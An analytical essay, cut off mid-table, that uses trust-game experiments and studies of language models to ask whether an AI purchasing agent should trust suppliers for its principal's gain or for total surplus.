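# Whether an AI agent's trust in counterparts serves its principal or only total surplus

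## The trust game and the two aims an agent could have

People and firms have begun to let AI systems buy, sell and negotiate for them. Such a system will sometimes have to decide whether to trust someone, which means handing over something of value first and relying on the other side to give something back later. Economists have studied this decision for decades, mostly with a two-person experiment called the trust game. In that game, trusting can make the two players richer in total but leave the one who trusted poorer. Anyone who builds or instructs an AI agent therefore has to decide whether it should trust when doing so benefits the party it works for, or whenever that party and the counterpart together come out ahead.

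Suppose a company lets an AI system order parts from a supplier abroad. The supplier has to buy materials before it can produce anything, and if it must wait for the company's money, it may have to borrow. The Export-Import Bank of the United States describes working-capital loans for this purpose in its guide *5 ways to get paid for exports and trade financing options*. If the company pays in advance, the supplier can avoid the loan and its interest, so the parts cost less to make. But the company then has only the supplier's promise until the parts arrive. As the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says of importers, "any payment is a donation until the goods are received."

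Designs for commerce between AI agents already contain this order of moves. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for tying AI agents to accountable owners, uses a laptop purchase as its motivating example. The user's agent finds the merchant's agent, the two verify each other's identities, and the merchant's agent checks the stock. The user's agent then pays, within limits the user has authorised, and the merchant's agent confirms the order and starts delivery only after payment. The identity checks guard against impostors and hijacked agents, but they do not ensure that a correctly identified merchant will deliver what he owes.

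The company is the *principal*, whose money is at risk. The *agent* is the AI system that decides on the company's behalf. The supplier is the *counterpart*, who receives the money and decides how much to give back. The *truster* is whoever moves first and hands over the money (experimenters also write "trustor", "sender" or "investor"). In laboratory experiments, the truster usually decides about her own money. When an agent does the trusting, the agent decides but the principal gains or loses, so the truster's payoffs below are the principal's.

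### The game, move by move

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the standard version of the trust game as the "investment game". The truster has an endowment E, which was $10 in the experiment, and sends any part of it, s, to an anonymous counterpart. The experimenter multiplies s by a factor k, which was 3, so the counterpart receives ks. The counterpart may then return any amount y, from zero to ks, and the game ends. The experimenter does not multiply the return, so each dollar sent back costs the counterpart one dollar.

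The payoffs are:

- the principal ends with E − s + y;
- the counterpart gains ks − y;
- the two together hold E + (k − 1)s.

If the truster had sent nothing, the two would have held E between them. The difference, (k − 1)s, is the *surplus*, the joint gain over not trusting, however the parties divide it. The return y does not affect the surplus because it is a transfer from the counterpart to the principal. The principal's own gain over not trusting is y − s, which does depend on the return. The *return share*, q = y/(ks), is the fraction of the amount received that the counterpart gives back. It measures the counterpart's generosity independently of the size of the stake.

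Now put the company in the truster's place with an endowment of 10 (thousands of dollars, say) and a multiplier of 3, and let its agent send everything. The supplier has 30 in hand. The return may take the form of goods, in which case y is what the goods are worth to the company. Four possible returns give these results:

| Return (y) | Return share (q) | Principal ends with | Principal's gain | Counterpart's gain | Surplus |
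|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 30 | 20 |
| 6 | 1/5 | 6 | −4 | 24 | 20 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 1/2 | 15 | +5 | 15 | 20 |

The surplus is 20 in every row because it depends only on the amount sent. The principal's result runs from a loss of 10 to a gain of 5, and the principal gains exactly when y exceeds s.

In the second row, the supplier returns 6, which leaves the company 4 poorer than if its agent had sent nothing. An observer who looked only at the return might miss this loss and call the exchange a modest success. *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, an experimental study that uses the same payoffs, also compares the return with the stake. It counts a counterpart who returns less than the stake as having betrayed the truster, since the truster would have done better to send nothing.

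According to EconPort's *Investment Game*, an entry in an online handbook of experimental economics, both players in the original experiment began with $10. If the truster sent all of hers, the counterpart held $40 rather than the $30 she would have held without her own endowment. The pair started with $20 and finished with $40, so the surplus was still $20, and the truster still needed more than $10 back to come out ahead. The same holds in the replication in *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies* (Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro, 2015), where every player got a $10 fee and the investors got another $10 to invest. In the original experiment, the counterpart's endowment does mean that she had to return $20, rather than $15, for both players to end up with the same amount. That may matter to a counterpart who cares about fair shares, but it doesn't change the surplus or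 the principal's gain.

### Where the two aims part

An agent that aimed only to maximize total surplus would always send its whole endowment, because the surplus, (k − 1)s, rises with every unit sent. It would have no reason to ask how much the counterpart was likely to return. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019), a review of the experimental literature, notes that people who care about efficiency may likewise send money without expecting any of it back. An agent that aimed only to maximize its principal's gain would send money only when it expected to get back more than it sent.

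Both agents pay in advance when the supplier will return 15 out of 30. When the supplier will return only 6, the surplus-seeking agent still pays and the other declines. The two agents can also rank a pair of deals in opposite orders. If an agent sends 5 and gets 9 back, the surplus is 10 and the principal gains 4. If it sends 10 and gets 6 back, the surplus is 20 but the principal loses 4.

Researchers who test AI negotiators have started to distinguish the principal's gain from the total surplus. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies large language model agents that bargain with suppliers for a firm. It compares their conduct with a theoretical equilibrium to identify when an agent creates value, transfers it to the counterparty, or destroys it through delay or by accepting terms it should have refused. In those terms, a trust game agent that sends 10 and gets 6 back has created 20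 and given the counterpart 24, including 4 of the principal's own money. The paper also points out that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers too small to be worth a human negotiator's time, so systematic errors spread across transactions along with the gains. An agent that aimed only at total surplus would repeat the loss of 4 in transaction after transaction.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for personal agents that bargain for their users, starts from the duties an agent legally owes a principal. It defines loyalty as never binding the principal to terms worse than the principal's current limit. It also records how often an agent reaches agreement, but does not treat that rate as a measure of any of these duties. This seems right, and it applies to trust as well, since how often an agent trusts does not by itself show how well it serves anyone. But unlike a negotiator,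 who can read the terms before accepting them, an agent in the trust game commits the money before it learns the terms. An observer can therefore judge its loyalty only by what it had reason to expect when it committed the money.

### How far the model fits

Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi set out four features of a situation of trust, as listed by the sociologist James Coleman. The truster acts voluntarily. Time passes between her choice and the counterpart's. The counterpart can honour or abuse trust only if she has first shown it. If he abuses it fully, she ends up worse off than if she had never trusted him. Paying a supplier in advance has all four features. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi add a fifth, which they think makes the situation economically interesting: trust should maximise the sum of the payoffs. The fourth and fifth features together create the conflict between the two aims, because trust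 can increase the pair's total payoff while leaving the truster worse off.

In the trust game, the experimenter triples the money as soon as the truster sends it, so the surplus exists before the counterpart decides anything. A real supplier, by contrast, might take the advance and produce nothing. That transfers money without creating a surplus, so an agent with either aim would want to avoid the deal. An agent serving its principal and one maximizing total surplus could choose differently when a supplier uses the advance productively but shares too little of the benefit, for instance by sending fewer parts than the price would justify.

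In other versions of the game, betrayal destroys only part of the joint gain. In an earlier one by the economist David Kreps, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi also describe, both players get nothing if the truster declines. If she trusts and the counterpart honours it, each gets $10. If he abuses it, he gets $15 and she loses $5. Abuse halves the total from $20 to $10, but that is still more than nothing, so an agent that maximised the total would trust even a counterpart who was certain to cheat. A game that McCabe, Rigdon and Smith analyse has a similar structure. The players have $20 each without trust, $25 each if the second player splits the proceeds evenly, and $15 and $30 if the second player takes the larger share. The cheated truster loses $5, but the pair still gains $5. The two aims can therefore conflict even when betrayal reduces the total, as long as some of the joint gain remains.

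### Pareto improvements

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. This is a stricter test than a rise in total surplus. In the running example, all four returns produce a surplus of 20, but only the returns of 10 and 15 are Pareto improvements on keeping the money. With a return of 10, the principal breaks even and the supplier takes the whole surplus. With a return of 15, both sides gain. Returns of 0 and 6 are not Pareto improvements because the principal loses money.

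More generally, trust yields a Pareto improvement when the return is at least s, and both sides strictly gain when it lies between s and ks. Because k is greater than 1, any positive stake allows some division of the proceeds that leaves both parties better off than no trust at all. But the counterpart alone chooses the division, after receiving the money.

### Why theory predicts no trust

Game theorists use *backward induction* to predict what two players will do in a game like this. They work out the best choice at the last move, then the best choice at the move before it, assuming that the earlier player foresees the later one's choice.

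EconPort's *Trust Game* applies the method to a simplified version with two choices for each player. Each begins with $5. The first player can keep her money, or pass all of it and have it tripled to $15. The second player can then return $7.50, which leaves her with $7.50 and him with $12.50, or keep everything, which leaves her with nothing and him with $20. The method starts with the last choice. A second player who wants only money prefers $20 to $12.50, so he keeps everything. The first player foresees this and keeps her $5. Both end with $5, though each would have preferred the outcome in which she passes the money and he returns $7.50.

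The full game works the same way. However much the counterpart has received, he loses one unit for each unit he returns and gains nothing, since no later move can reward him. Keeping everything is therefore a dominant strategy, as Jiang and colleagues note, meaning that it leaves him with the most whatever the other side has done. If y is always 0, the principal ends with E − s, so the best choice of s is 0. Sending nothing and returning nothing is the game's only *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning that each player's plan is the best reply to the other's at every point the game could reach. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which has language models play the same game with 10 tokens and a tripled stake, uses this equilibrium as its theoretical reference point.

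In the running example, then, self-interested strangers end with 10 for the company and nothing for the supplier, when 15 each was available.

The prediction assumes that both players care only about their own money, that each is sure the other does too, and that they meet only once. Berg and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude the usual supports of trust: a reputation to protect in later rounds, a contract made beforehand, and the threat of punishment. Real suppliers usually face at least one of these.

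The truster holds back because she expects the counterpart to keep everything. Self-interest alone would not stop her, since even a truster who cared only about money would send 10 if she expected 15 back. *Gender Differences in Trust and Reciprocity*, by Chaudhuri and Gangadharan, sets out the same backward induction and stresses that trust depends on expected repayment. The expectation that the counterpart will keep everything is often wrong about people, who do trust and repay strangers in such experiments. In the 1995 study, 30 of the 32 first movers sent something, according to EconPort's summary, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*.

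There is also a theoretical reason not to rely too heavily on the expectation. McCabe and colleagues observe that the no-trust equilibrium in their game is not evolutionarily stable. In a population where nobody trusts, counterparts never get to choose between repaying and cheating. Those who would repay therefore earn as much as those who would cheat, so selection doesn't eliminate them.

An agent that holds a principal's 10 therefore cannot base its decision on either the equilibrium or the surplus. It has to know when a single act of trust is profitable for the principal, given that counterparts differ and the agent sees the return only after it has paid. It also has to know what a long relationship changes, since a supplier who hopes for the next order has a reason to repay that is absent from the one-shot game. A separate question is who may choose between the two aims, the principal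 whose money is at stake or the designer who builds the agent for many principals.

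## When a single act of trust pays the principal

Suppose an agent will deal with a supplier only once, and nothing obliges the supplier to repay. If the agent sends s, the supplier receives ks and returns a share q of it, so the principal gains (kq − 1)s. The agent does not know q when it pays, so it must estimate q̄, the average share returned among the suppliers it might be facing. The principal's expected gain is (kq̄ − 1)s, which is positive only if q̄ is greater than 1/k.

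With a tripled stake, then, trust pays on average only if counterparts return more than a third of what they receive. In the running example, that means more than 10 out of 30. The threshold rises as the multiplier falls:

| Multiplier (k) | Supplier holds after a stake of 10 | Break-even return share (1/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.91 |

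Tripling is a large gain by the standards of ordinary trade. If an advance only saves a supplier the interest on a loan, 10 paid early might let him deliver parts worth 11 to the company. The company then loses money if he holds back more than an eleventh of that value. An agent that used the laboratory's threshold of one third in such a business would trust far too readily.

Because some counterparts split the money and others keep it all, the condition can usefully be restated as a probability. If a supplier returns 15 with probability p and otherwise nothing, the expected return of 15p exceeds the stake of 10 only when p is above 2/3. If a bad supplier would still return 6, the principal risks losing 4 to gain 5, and p only has to exceed 4/9.

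### Everything or nothing

A *risk-neutral* principal cares only about a gamble's average payoff. Suppose that q̄ is the same whatever amount the agent sends. The expected gain, (kq̄ − 1)s, is then linear in s. If q̄ is above 1/k, each extra unit sent increases the expected gain, so the agent should send the whole endowment. If q̄ is below 1/k, each extra unit reduces it, so the agent should send nothing. If q̄ equals 1/k, the amount sent makes no difference to the expected gain.

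With an endowment of 10 and a tripled stake, two possible average shares give these results:

| Amount sent | Principal's expected total if q̄ = 0.3 | Principal's expected total if q̄ = 0.4 | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 12 | 20 |

Sending 5 is never the best choice in this table. It earns half the available profit when trust pays, incurs half the avoidable loss when it doesn't, and produces half the possible surplus in both cases. Yet people send about half on average. According to EconPort, trusters in the 1995 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe sent an average of $5.16 of their $10. Only five of the 32 sent everything. In the Melbourne experiment of Chaudhuri and Gangadharan, the average was 4.33 out of 10 Australian dollars, and those who expected a larger percentage back sent more. A risk-neutral truster would also respond to her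 expectations, but she would switch from sending nothing to sending everything as the expected share passed one third.

Uncertainty about the counterpart doesn't by itself justify sending half. If an agent thinks that a supplier is equally likely to return 20% or 50%, the average is 35%. This is just above a third, so a risk-neutral principal would want the agent to send everything. A truster may have motives other than money, such as concern for the counterpart. But for a principal who wants only money, sending a middling amount is justified only by risk aversion or by a return share that changes with the amount sent.

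A risk-averse principal gives up some average gain for a smaller chance of a large loss. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Suppose that three suppliers in four return half of what they receive and the fourth returns nothing. Sending 10 then yields 11.25 on average, a gain of 1.25. A principal with total wealth W and logarithmic utility wants the s that maximises

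¾ ln(W + s/2) + ¼ ln(W − s),

and setting the derivative to zero gives s = W/4. If the 10 is all that she owns, the agent should send 2.5. If she owns 20, it should send 5, and if she owns 40 or more, it should send the whole 10.

A person who stakes a large part of her savings may have good reason to send only half, but a company with millions in the bank has almost no reason to do so when the stake is ten thousand dollars. The company can also spread its advances over several suppliers, which reduces the variation without reducing the average gain. Risk aversion can only lower the right amount to send, so it cannot justify trusting a counterpart whose expected return is below break-even.

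The other justification applies even to a risk-neutral principal. Suppose counterparts return a smaller share of larger sums, for instance q̄ = 1/2 − s/60. With a tripled stake, the expected gain is s/2 − s²/20, which peaks at 1.25 when s = 5 and falls to zero at s = 10. The loyal agent should now send half, while an agent that maximised surplus would still send everything.

In this case the break-even condition is no longer enough to decide how much to send. At a stake of 8 the average return share is about 0.37, which is above a third, and the principal still makes a profit of 0.8. But she would have made more with a stake of 5, because the last three units brought back less than three units in total. An agent should therefore ask whether the next unit sent will bring back more than one unit, not only whether the whole stake will make a profit.

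The 1995 experiment contains a hint of such a pattern. Berg and colleagues also ran a second treatment, which they called "social history", in which new participants first read a summary of what the original 32 pairs had done. EconPort gives the average returns for the two most interesting stakes:

| Treatment | Average return on $5 | Truster's gain | Average return on $10 | Truster's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
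| No history | $7.17 | $2.17 | $10.20 | $0.20 |
| Social history | $7.14 | $2.14 | $13.17 | $3.17 |

Without the history, trusters did better on average by sending $5 than by sending $10, since the second $5 brought back only about $3. With the history, the second $5 brought back about $6, so sending all $10 was more profitable. But without the history, only six people sent $5 and only five sent $10, so one or two generous or selfish counterparts could have produced the difference. These results give an agent reason to check whether the share returned changes with the amount sent, but there are too few of them to establish which way it changes.

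### What strangers return

Across all stakes, EconPort reports that trusters in the original treatment lost an average of $0.50, so the average counterpart returned about $4.66 of the $15.48 received. That is about 30%, just under break-even. A truster who sent more than $1 was unlikely to get a result close to the average. Of the 28 counterparts these trusters met, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than the truster had sent.

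The thirty people who sent money made a loss overall, sending $165 and getting back about $149. The eleven who sent $5 or $10 sent $80 in total and got back about $94, while the other nineteen sent $85 and got back only about $55. The returns on $5 and $10, which Chaudhuri and Gangadharan quote, were both profitable, so a reader who sees only those two figures could wrongly conclude that trust paid.

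In the social history treatment, trusters gained money on average instead of losing it. They sent slightly more, $5.36 on average, and got back $6.46, a gain of $1.10. The return share was about 40%. Only six of the 24 counterparts who were sent more than $1 returned a dollar or nothing. However, the difference in returns between the treatments was significant only at the 10% level, so chance may plausibly explain part of it.

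A much larger sample comes from *Trust games*, a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin (2011) that statistically pools the results of 162 replications of the game, with more than 23,000 participants. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) use it as their human benchmark in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* and report its mean return share as 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.114.

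At that share, trust in a tripled game gives the principal a small gain. If the company's agent sends 10, the supplier returns 11.16 out of 30, so the company gains 1.16 and the supplier gains 18.84. The company took all the risk but gets only about 6% of the surplus of 20, and the supplier gets the other 94%. The principal's part of the surplus is (kq − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the multiplier and q is the share returned. In a tripled game, a supplier who returned half of what he held would leave the principal with only a quarter of the surplus. He would have to return two thirds for the two sides to gain equally.

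With the same return share, the principal would lose money in a game that only doubled the stake. The supplier would return 7.44 out of 20, so the principal would lose 2.56 while the pair gained 10. The loss would probably be larger, because Johnson and Mislin found that counterparts return a smaller share when the multiplier is lower. A lower multiplier therefore raises the share the principal needs to break even and reduces the share she can expect. If the average of 0.372 mixes doubled and tripled games, it also somewhat understates the share counterparts return when the stake is tripled.

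An earlier version of the meta-analysis, Johnson and Mislin's *Cultures of Kindness*, describes the data in more detail. It covers 84 replications in 29 countries, all of which doubled or tripled the stake, and treats the average of each replication as one observation. It calculates the return share by dividing the average amount returned by the average amount counterparts had available. This is the right measure for a principal because it gives large stakes more weight than small ones, and so shows whether the trusters as a group made money.

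The replications varied widely, with trusters sending an average of 31% of their endowment in one study and 76% in another. Counterparts returned a larger share when the truster's endowment was larger, when they had a separate endowment of their own, and when the multiplier was higher. Students returned less than other people. Johnson and Mislin had predicted the first three effects because they expected people to give more when they feel richer. That may be true of participants who have just received an unexpected sum from an experimenter, but it is much less clear that a supplier with a healthy balance sheet would deliver more than one short of cash.

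### How trust can break even and still show a profit

Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, cite a survey by the economist Colin Camerer, who judged it a fairly robust finding that the return to trust is around zero. They add that trusters lost money in the 1995 study and in many later ones. Both claims seem to conflict with a meta-analytic mean that implies a profit of nearly 12% on the stake.

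The two findings are closer than they look. If the counterpart returns a share q of the tripled stake, the principal gains 3q − 1 per unit sent, so each percentage point of return share changes her result by three percentage points of the stake. In the first treatment of 1995, a return share of 30% produced a loss of about 10%; in the second, a share of 40% produced a gain of about 20%. A study one standard deviation below the meta-analysis mean would show a loss of about 23%, and one a standard deviation above it a gain of about 46%. Average return shares close to a third will therefore produce both profits and losses, even though counterparts behave broadly alike in every study.

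Small samples add to the scatter. Suppose each counterpart returns either half or nothing, and the true average is 0.372. With 32 pairs, the size of the original treatment, the standard error of the average share would be about 0.039. That is as large as the distance between 0.372 and the break-even share of a third, so about one such experiment in six would show a loss by chance alone.

Results also vary with the design of the experiments and the people who take part. A survey that includes many student samples and doubled stakes will show a lower average return from trust than one that includes few. A return of "around zero" means that trusting the average stranger gains the principal very little, so the agent's decision depends almost entirely on what it can learn about the counterpart and the deal.

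### Language models as counterparts

An agent's counterpart may increasingly be another AI system. Yan and colleagues tried to measure language models' *priors* about counterparts in the trust game. A model's prior is the distribution of return shares it predicts before it has any evidence about a particular person.

The method starts from an arbitrary return share, say 0.9. A program generates five past transactions, with stakes of $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9 and a multiplier of 3, in which the counterpart returns each dollar with probability 0.9. The model reads the five results and predicts the share that a counterpart will return in a new transaction. The program then uses this prediction in place of 0.9 to generate five new transactions, and the cycle repeats. Five transactions provide little evidence, so the model's own expectations influence every prediction. After enough rounds, the starting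 value no longer affects the predictions. If the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the predictions then follow its prior.

Yan and colleagues ran 270 such chains of 30 rounds for each of 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared each model's predictions with the human benchmark using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero for a perfect match. GPT-4.1 came closest to the benchmark, with a divergence of 0.130. Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 predicted lower returns than the human mean of 0.372. The predictions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each had two separate peaks, as if for two kinds of counterpart.

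Yan and colleagues prompted each model to imagine that it was a researcher who studies human players and to predict what a player would do, so these numbers should not be read as the shares that the models would themselves return. For GPT-4.1, they also tested whether the elicited prior predicted the model's own conduct, by having it play the counterpart after it had seen one earlier transaction. The prior predicted its returns better than assuming that all shares are equally likely (a typical error of 0.119 against 0.161), but only slightly better than the human benchmark (0.127).

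The benchmark may also understate how much individuals vary. The design of the earlier meta-analysis suggests that the standard deviation of 0.114 describes the averages of whole replications, which vary much less than individual people do. If so, the twelve counterparts who kept practically everything in 1995 would be extreme outliers in that distribution. The invented transactions have a similar weakness, because a counterpart who decides on each dollar separately will almost never keep all of a large sum. A close match to the benchmark therefore does not show that a model can estimate how often an individual cheats.

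Another experiment may matter more to an agent dealing with a language model. Yan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 who the truster was, and its mean predicted return share ranged from 0.298 to 0.447 depending on the description. With a tripled stake, the truster would lose about 11% at the low end and gain 34% at the high end. When they varied the truster's warmth and competence separately, warmth mattered much more. Their estimates imply that a competent but cold truster would get back a share of about 0.20, a warm but incompetent one 0.35, and one with both qualities 0.45. If these predictions carried over to behavior, a company's purchasing agent that seemed competent but cold would lose money on a counterpart that repaid a warmer agent well.

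It is doubtful how far these results apply to a merchant's agent, because the models made predictions about imaginary players with nothing at stake, while the agent acts under the merchant's instructions, which may tell it to keep as much as the rules allow. Because the models differ, a result for one version is also weak evidence about its successor. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the return share may depend on the amount sent. Their method assumes it does not, but this dependence determines how much an agent should send, as shown above. An agent that knows nothing else could use such priors as a rough starting point, but evidence about how the merchant's system has actually behaved should quickly outweigh them.

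### The counterpart's temptation

People deciding whether to trust tend to look at their own payoffs and neglect the other side's. Evans and Krueger (2014) studied this in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, using a two-choice trust game in which the counterpart either shares the proceeds or keeps the larger part. They describe each game by two numbers, risk and temptation. *Risk* is the truster's loss if betrayed, divided by the difference between her payoffs when the counterpart shares and when he keeps the larger part. *Temptation* is the extra amount the counterpart gets by keeping the larger part, as a fraction of his total payoff when he does so.

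In the running example, suppose the supplier can either return 15 out of 30 or keep everything. Risk is 10/15, or 2/3, and temptation is 15/30, or 1/2. The risk equals the break-even probability derived earlier for this case, and the algebra shows that the two are always equal. So a truster who knows only the risk knows how likely repayment must be for her to gain, on average, by trusting. To judge how likely repayment actually is, she has to consider the counterpart's position, including his temptation.

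In Evans and Krueger's first experiment, 57 Brown University students played 24 such games as trusters. For 33 of them, the computer hid each payoff in a box that opened only when they moved the mouse over it. In 31% of games, these trusters never looked at one or both of the two payoffs that determine temptation. They missed a payoff relevant to risk in only 15% of games, even though there were three of those to miss. Opening a box took almost no effort, and the participants were playing for money.

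The trusters' decisions reflected this neglect. Across the 24 games, counterparts shared much less often as temptation rose (a correlation of −0.81). Trusters trusted much less often as risk rose (−0.91), but their rate of trust was less closely related to temptation (−0.41). Trust had a positive expected value in only six of the games.

Trusters might have neglected temptation because they did not know that it mattered. To test this, Evans and Krueger repeated the games online with 74 trusters and 81 counterparts, then asked the trusters to predict how many counterparts would share in each game. On average, the trusters were a little too pessimistic, expecting 46% to share when 51% did. They understood that higher temptation meant less sharing, but they underestimated the effect. The results imply that sharing fell by about 39 percentage points between the games with low temptation (0.16)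 and those with high temptation (0.60), while trusters expected a fall of about 23.

They also underused their own expectations. A change in risk affected their decisions more than twice as strongly as a change in expectations worth the same amount of money. Evans and Krueger conclude that people trust too much when repayment is unlikely and too little when it is likely. Typical bonuses online were only 20 to 50 cents, but the pattern was the same in the laboratory, where participants earned more and trusted less.

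An agent that imitated human trusters could make the same mistake. Suppose a supplier can deliver parts worth 15 to the company and keep 15, or deliver parts worth 6 and keep 24. As before, trust is profitable on average if more than 4/9 of such suppliers deliver in full. If half of them do, the expected gain is 0.5. Now another buyer offers a premium for the same parts, so a supplier who under-delivers can make 30 instead of 24. The company's own payoffs have not changed, so an agent that looked only at those would still pay. But the temptation has risen from 0.375 to 0.5. If suppliers responded as strongly as the online participants did, the share delivering in full would fall from 50% to about 39%, and the expected gain would become a loss of about 0.5.

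The agent should estimate how much this kind of counterpart will return at each stake it could send, given what he can produce with the money and what he would gain by keeping it. A risk-neutral principal then wants the stake that maximizes the expected return minus the amount sent, and that stake may be zero. The average generosity of people in experiments is only a starting point for the estimate, and it comes from people who were mostly dealing with other people. They may return less to an agent than to someone who risks her own money.

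Records of similar deals would be better evidence, but the agent may need many of them. If counterparts return either half or nothing and the true average share is 0.372, the agent needs roughly 130 one-off deals before that average is two standard errors above a third. Few principals make that many comparable payments to strangers. A company that runs agents for thousands of principals could pool their records and learn much sooner which counterparts and deals are worth the risk.

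## Whether serving the principal means money or preferences

So far, an agent has counted as serving its principal if it makes her richer. Some principals want other things as well. The owner of a small firm may accept a slightly worse deal because she wants a local supplier to do well. An agent that turned down every deal on which she lost money would protect her bank balance but ignore part of what she wants.

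"Serving the principal" can mean serving her monetary payoff, her preferences or her considered interests. Her preferences are her own ranking of outcomes, which may reflect concern for other people. Her considered interests are what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think. Suppose the principal pays a supplier in advance because refusing would feel rude, loses money, and later wishes she had refused. Paying matched her preference at the time but served neither her finances nor her considered interests.

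### The weight on the counterpart

A weight, α, is a simple way to represent the principal's concern for the counterpart. She values one unit of money for him as much as α units for herself. The weight is 0 if she cares only about her own money, and negative if she would rather he lost money, perhaps because he also competes with her.

Trust changes the principal's money by y − s and the counterpart's by ks − y. It therefore serves a principal with weight α when

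(y − s) + α(ks − y) > 0,

which is the same as α > (s − y)/(ks − y). In the running example, the thresholds are:

| Return (y) | Principal's gain | Counterpart's gain | Trust serves her if α exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 30 | 1/3 |
| 3 | −7 | 27 | 0.26 |
| 6 | −4 | 24 | 1/6 |
| 9 | −1 | 21 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A principal with a weight of 0.2 would want her agent to pay a supplier who returns 6. She loses 4 but values his gain of 24 at 4.8. If the agent is unsure what the supplier will return, it can use the expected return in the same formula, provided she is risk-neutral.

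When α is 1, the return cancels out and the condition becomes (k − 1)s > 0, which holds for any positive stake. An agent built to maximise surplus therefore behaves as if its principal valued the supplier's money exactly as much as her own. It sets her α to 1, which few buyers would choose for themselves, though this may look neutral between the two sides. Choosing between the two aims means deciding whose α the agent should use.

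The difference between serving a principal's money and serving her preferences depends on the multiplier. If the stake is tripled, a principal who puts a weight of 0.4 on the supplier's gains wants to send everything, as a surplus maximiser would, even if the supplier returns nothing, because her weight is above 1/3. If an advance of 10 lets the supplier deliver at most 11, the threshold rises to 0.91 when he delivers nothing. Even if he delivers 9 of the 11, the principal loses 1 and he gains 2, so her weight would have to exceed 1/2. In ordinary trade, then, only a very generous principal would want her agent to trust a supplier when doing so loses her money.

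### Generosity

Trust games alone are not enough to determine α. A truster who sends $10 may expect $15 back, or she may expect $6 and not mind the loss. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, separated these motives by comparing games. At the University of Arizona, 32 pairs played the original trust game, and another 30 played a *dictator game*, in which the counterpart could not send anything back.

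In this dictator game, each dollar sent costs the sender $1 and gives the other player $3. A sender who cares only about the final amounts will send it only if she values a dollar for the other player at least 1/3 as much as a dollar for herself, which is also the threshold for trusting a counterpart who returns nothing. Nineteen of the 30 senders gave something. They sent $3.63 on average across all 30, compared with $5.97 in the trust game, and Cox attributes the $2.34 difference to trust. Taken at face value, these averages imply that senders in the trust game would have sent about 60% as much with no hope of a return.

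In Cox's experiment, counterparts returned $4.94 on average, so the average truster lost $1.03 and the average counterpart gained $12.97. But that exchange would have been worthwhile to a truster who gave the counterpart's gain a weight of only 0.08 relative to their own money, so people who lose money by trusting may still be getting what they want.

Cox also tested whether counterparts repay out of gratitude. In a third treatment, 32 people received the same sums as the counterparts in the trust game, but nobody had chosen to send them the money. They passed on $2.06 on average, less than half of the $4.94 that counterparts returned in the trust game. This result has held up less well than the one about trusters. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, recruited participants from an online labour market and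 found the effect of trust but not that of gratitude. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, found the same with Americans recruited online. So two studies with different participants have supported the finding that matters for α, that people send more when the other side can repay but still send something when it can't.

A single α describes these people only roughly. A sender with a constant α would give everything in the dictator game if α were above 1/3 and nothing if it were below. Eleven of Cox's senders gave nothing and four gave everything, but the other fifteen gave amounts in between. Their concern for the other player must have weakened as they grew poorer and he grew richer. An agent should therefore not assume that a weight it learned from small sums applies to large ones.

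Ashraf and colleagues had 359 students in Moscow, Cape Town and Boston play both trust and dictator games, so we can check whether those who give more also trust more. Trusters sent an average of 45 out of 100 units in the trust game, and participants gave 24 in the dictator game with a tripled stake. Of the 159 trusters who sent something and reported a usable expectation, only 36% expected a profit, while 26% expected to break even and 38% expected a loss.

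Expectations still explained most of the differences between trusters. A truster who expected the return share to be ten percentage points higher sent about 10 units more, holding her generosity constant. One who gave 10 units more in the dictator game sent about 4 more in the trust game. In the same study, 24 trusters sent less in the trust game than in the dictator game. This is a reason to doubt the simple subtraction that Cox used, because nobody should send less in the trust game if trust is just generosity plus a hope of profit.

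If the principal really wants to be generous, her agent should be generous on her behalf, because the money is hers and she may spend it on other people. But generosity in the laboratory is a poor estimate of a buyer's generosity towards a supplier. The participants were giving away money that an experimenter had just given them, and the recipient got three dollars for each dollar they gave. A principal may also prefer to be generous to someone other than a supplier who keeps most of an advance.

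### Risk and betrayal

In *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004), Bohnet and Zeckhauser tested whether people mind a risk more when it comes from another person than from chance. In their game, each player gets $10 if the truster declines to trust her counterpart. If she trusts him and he repays her, each gets $15. If he betrays her, she gets $8 and he gets $22. Trust raises the total from $20 to $30 whether or not he repays her.

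Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked participants for the smallest probability of repayment at which they would trust a counterpart. If the share of counterparts who chose to repay was at least this high, the truster's counterpart decided her payoff. Otherwise she kept her $10. She could not gain by stating a false minimum. A truster who wanted only to maximise her average earnings should have named 2/7, or about 0.29, since she risked $2 to gain $5.

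Other participants faced the same payoffs but with a random draw instead of a counterpart's choice. In one version, the draw also determined a passive second player's earnings, and in another there was no second player. The average minimum probabilities were:

| Who decides the outcome | Who else is affected | Average minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nobody | 0.37 |
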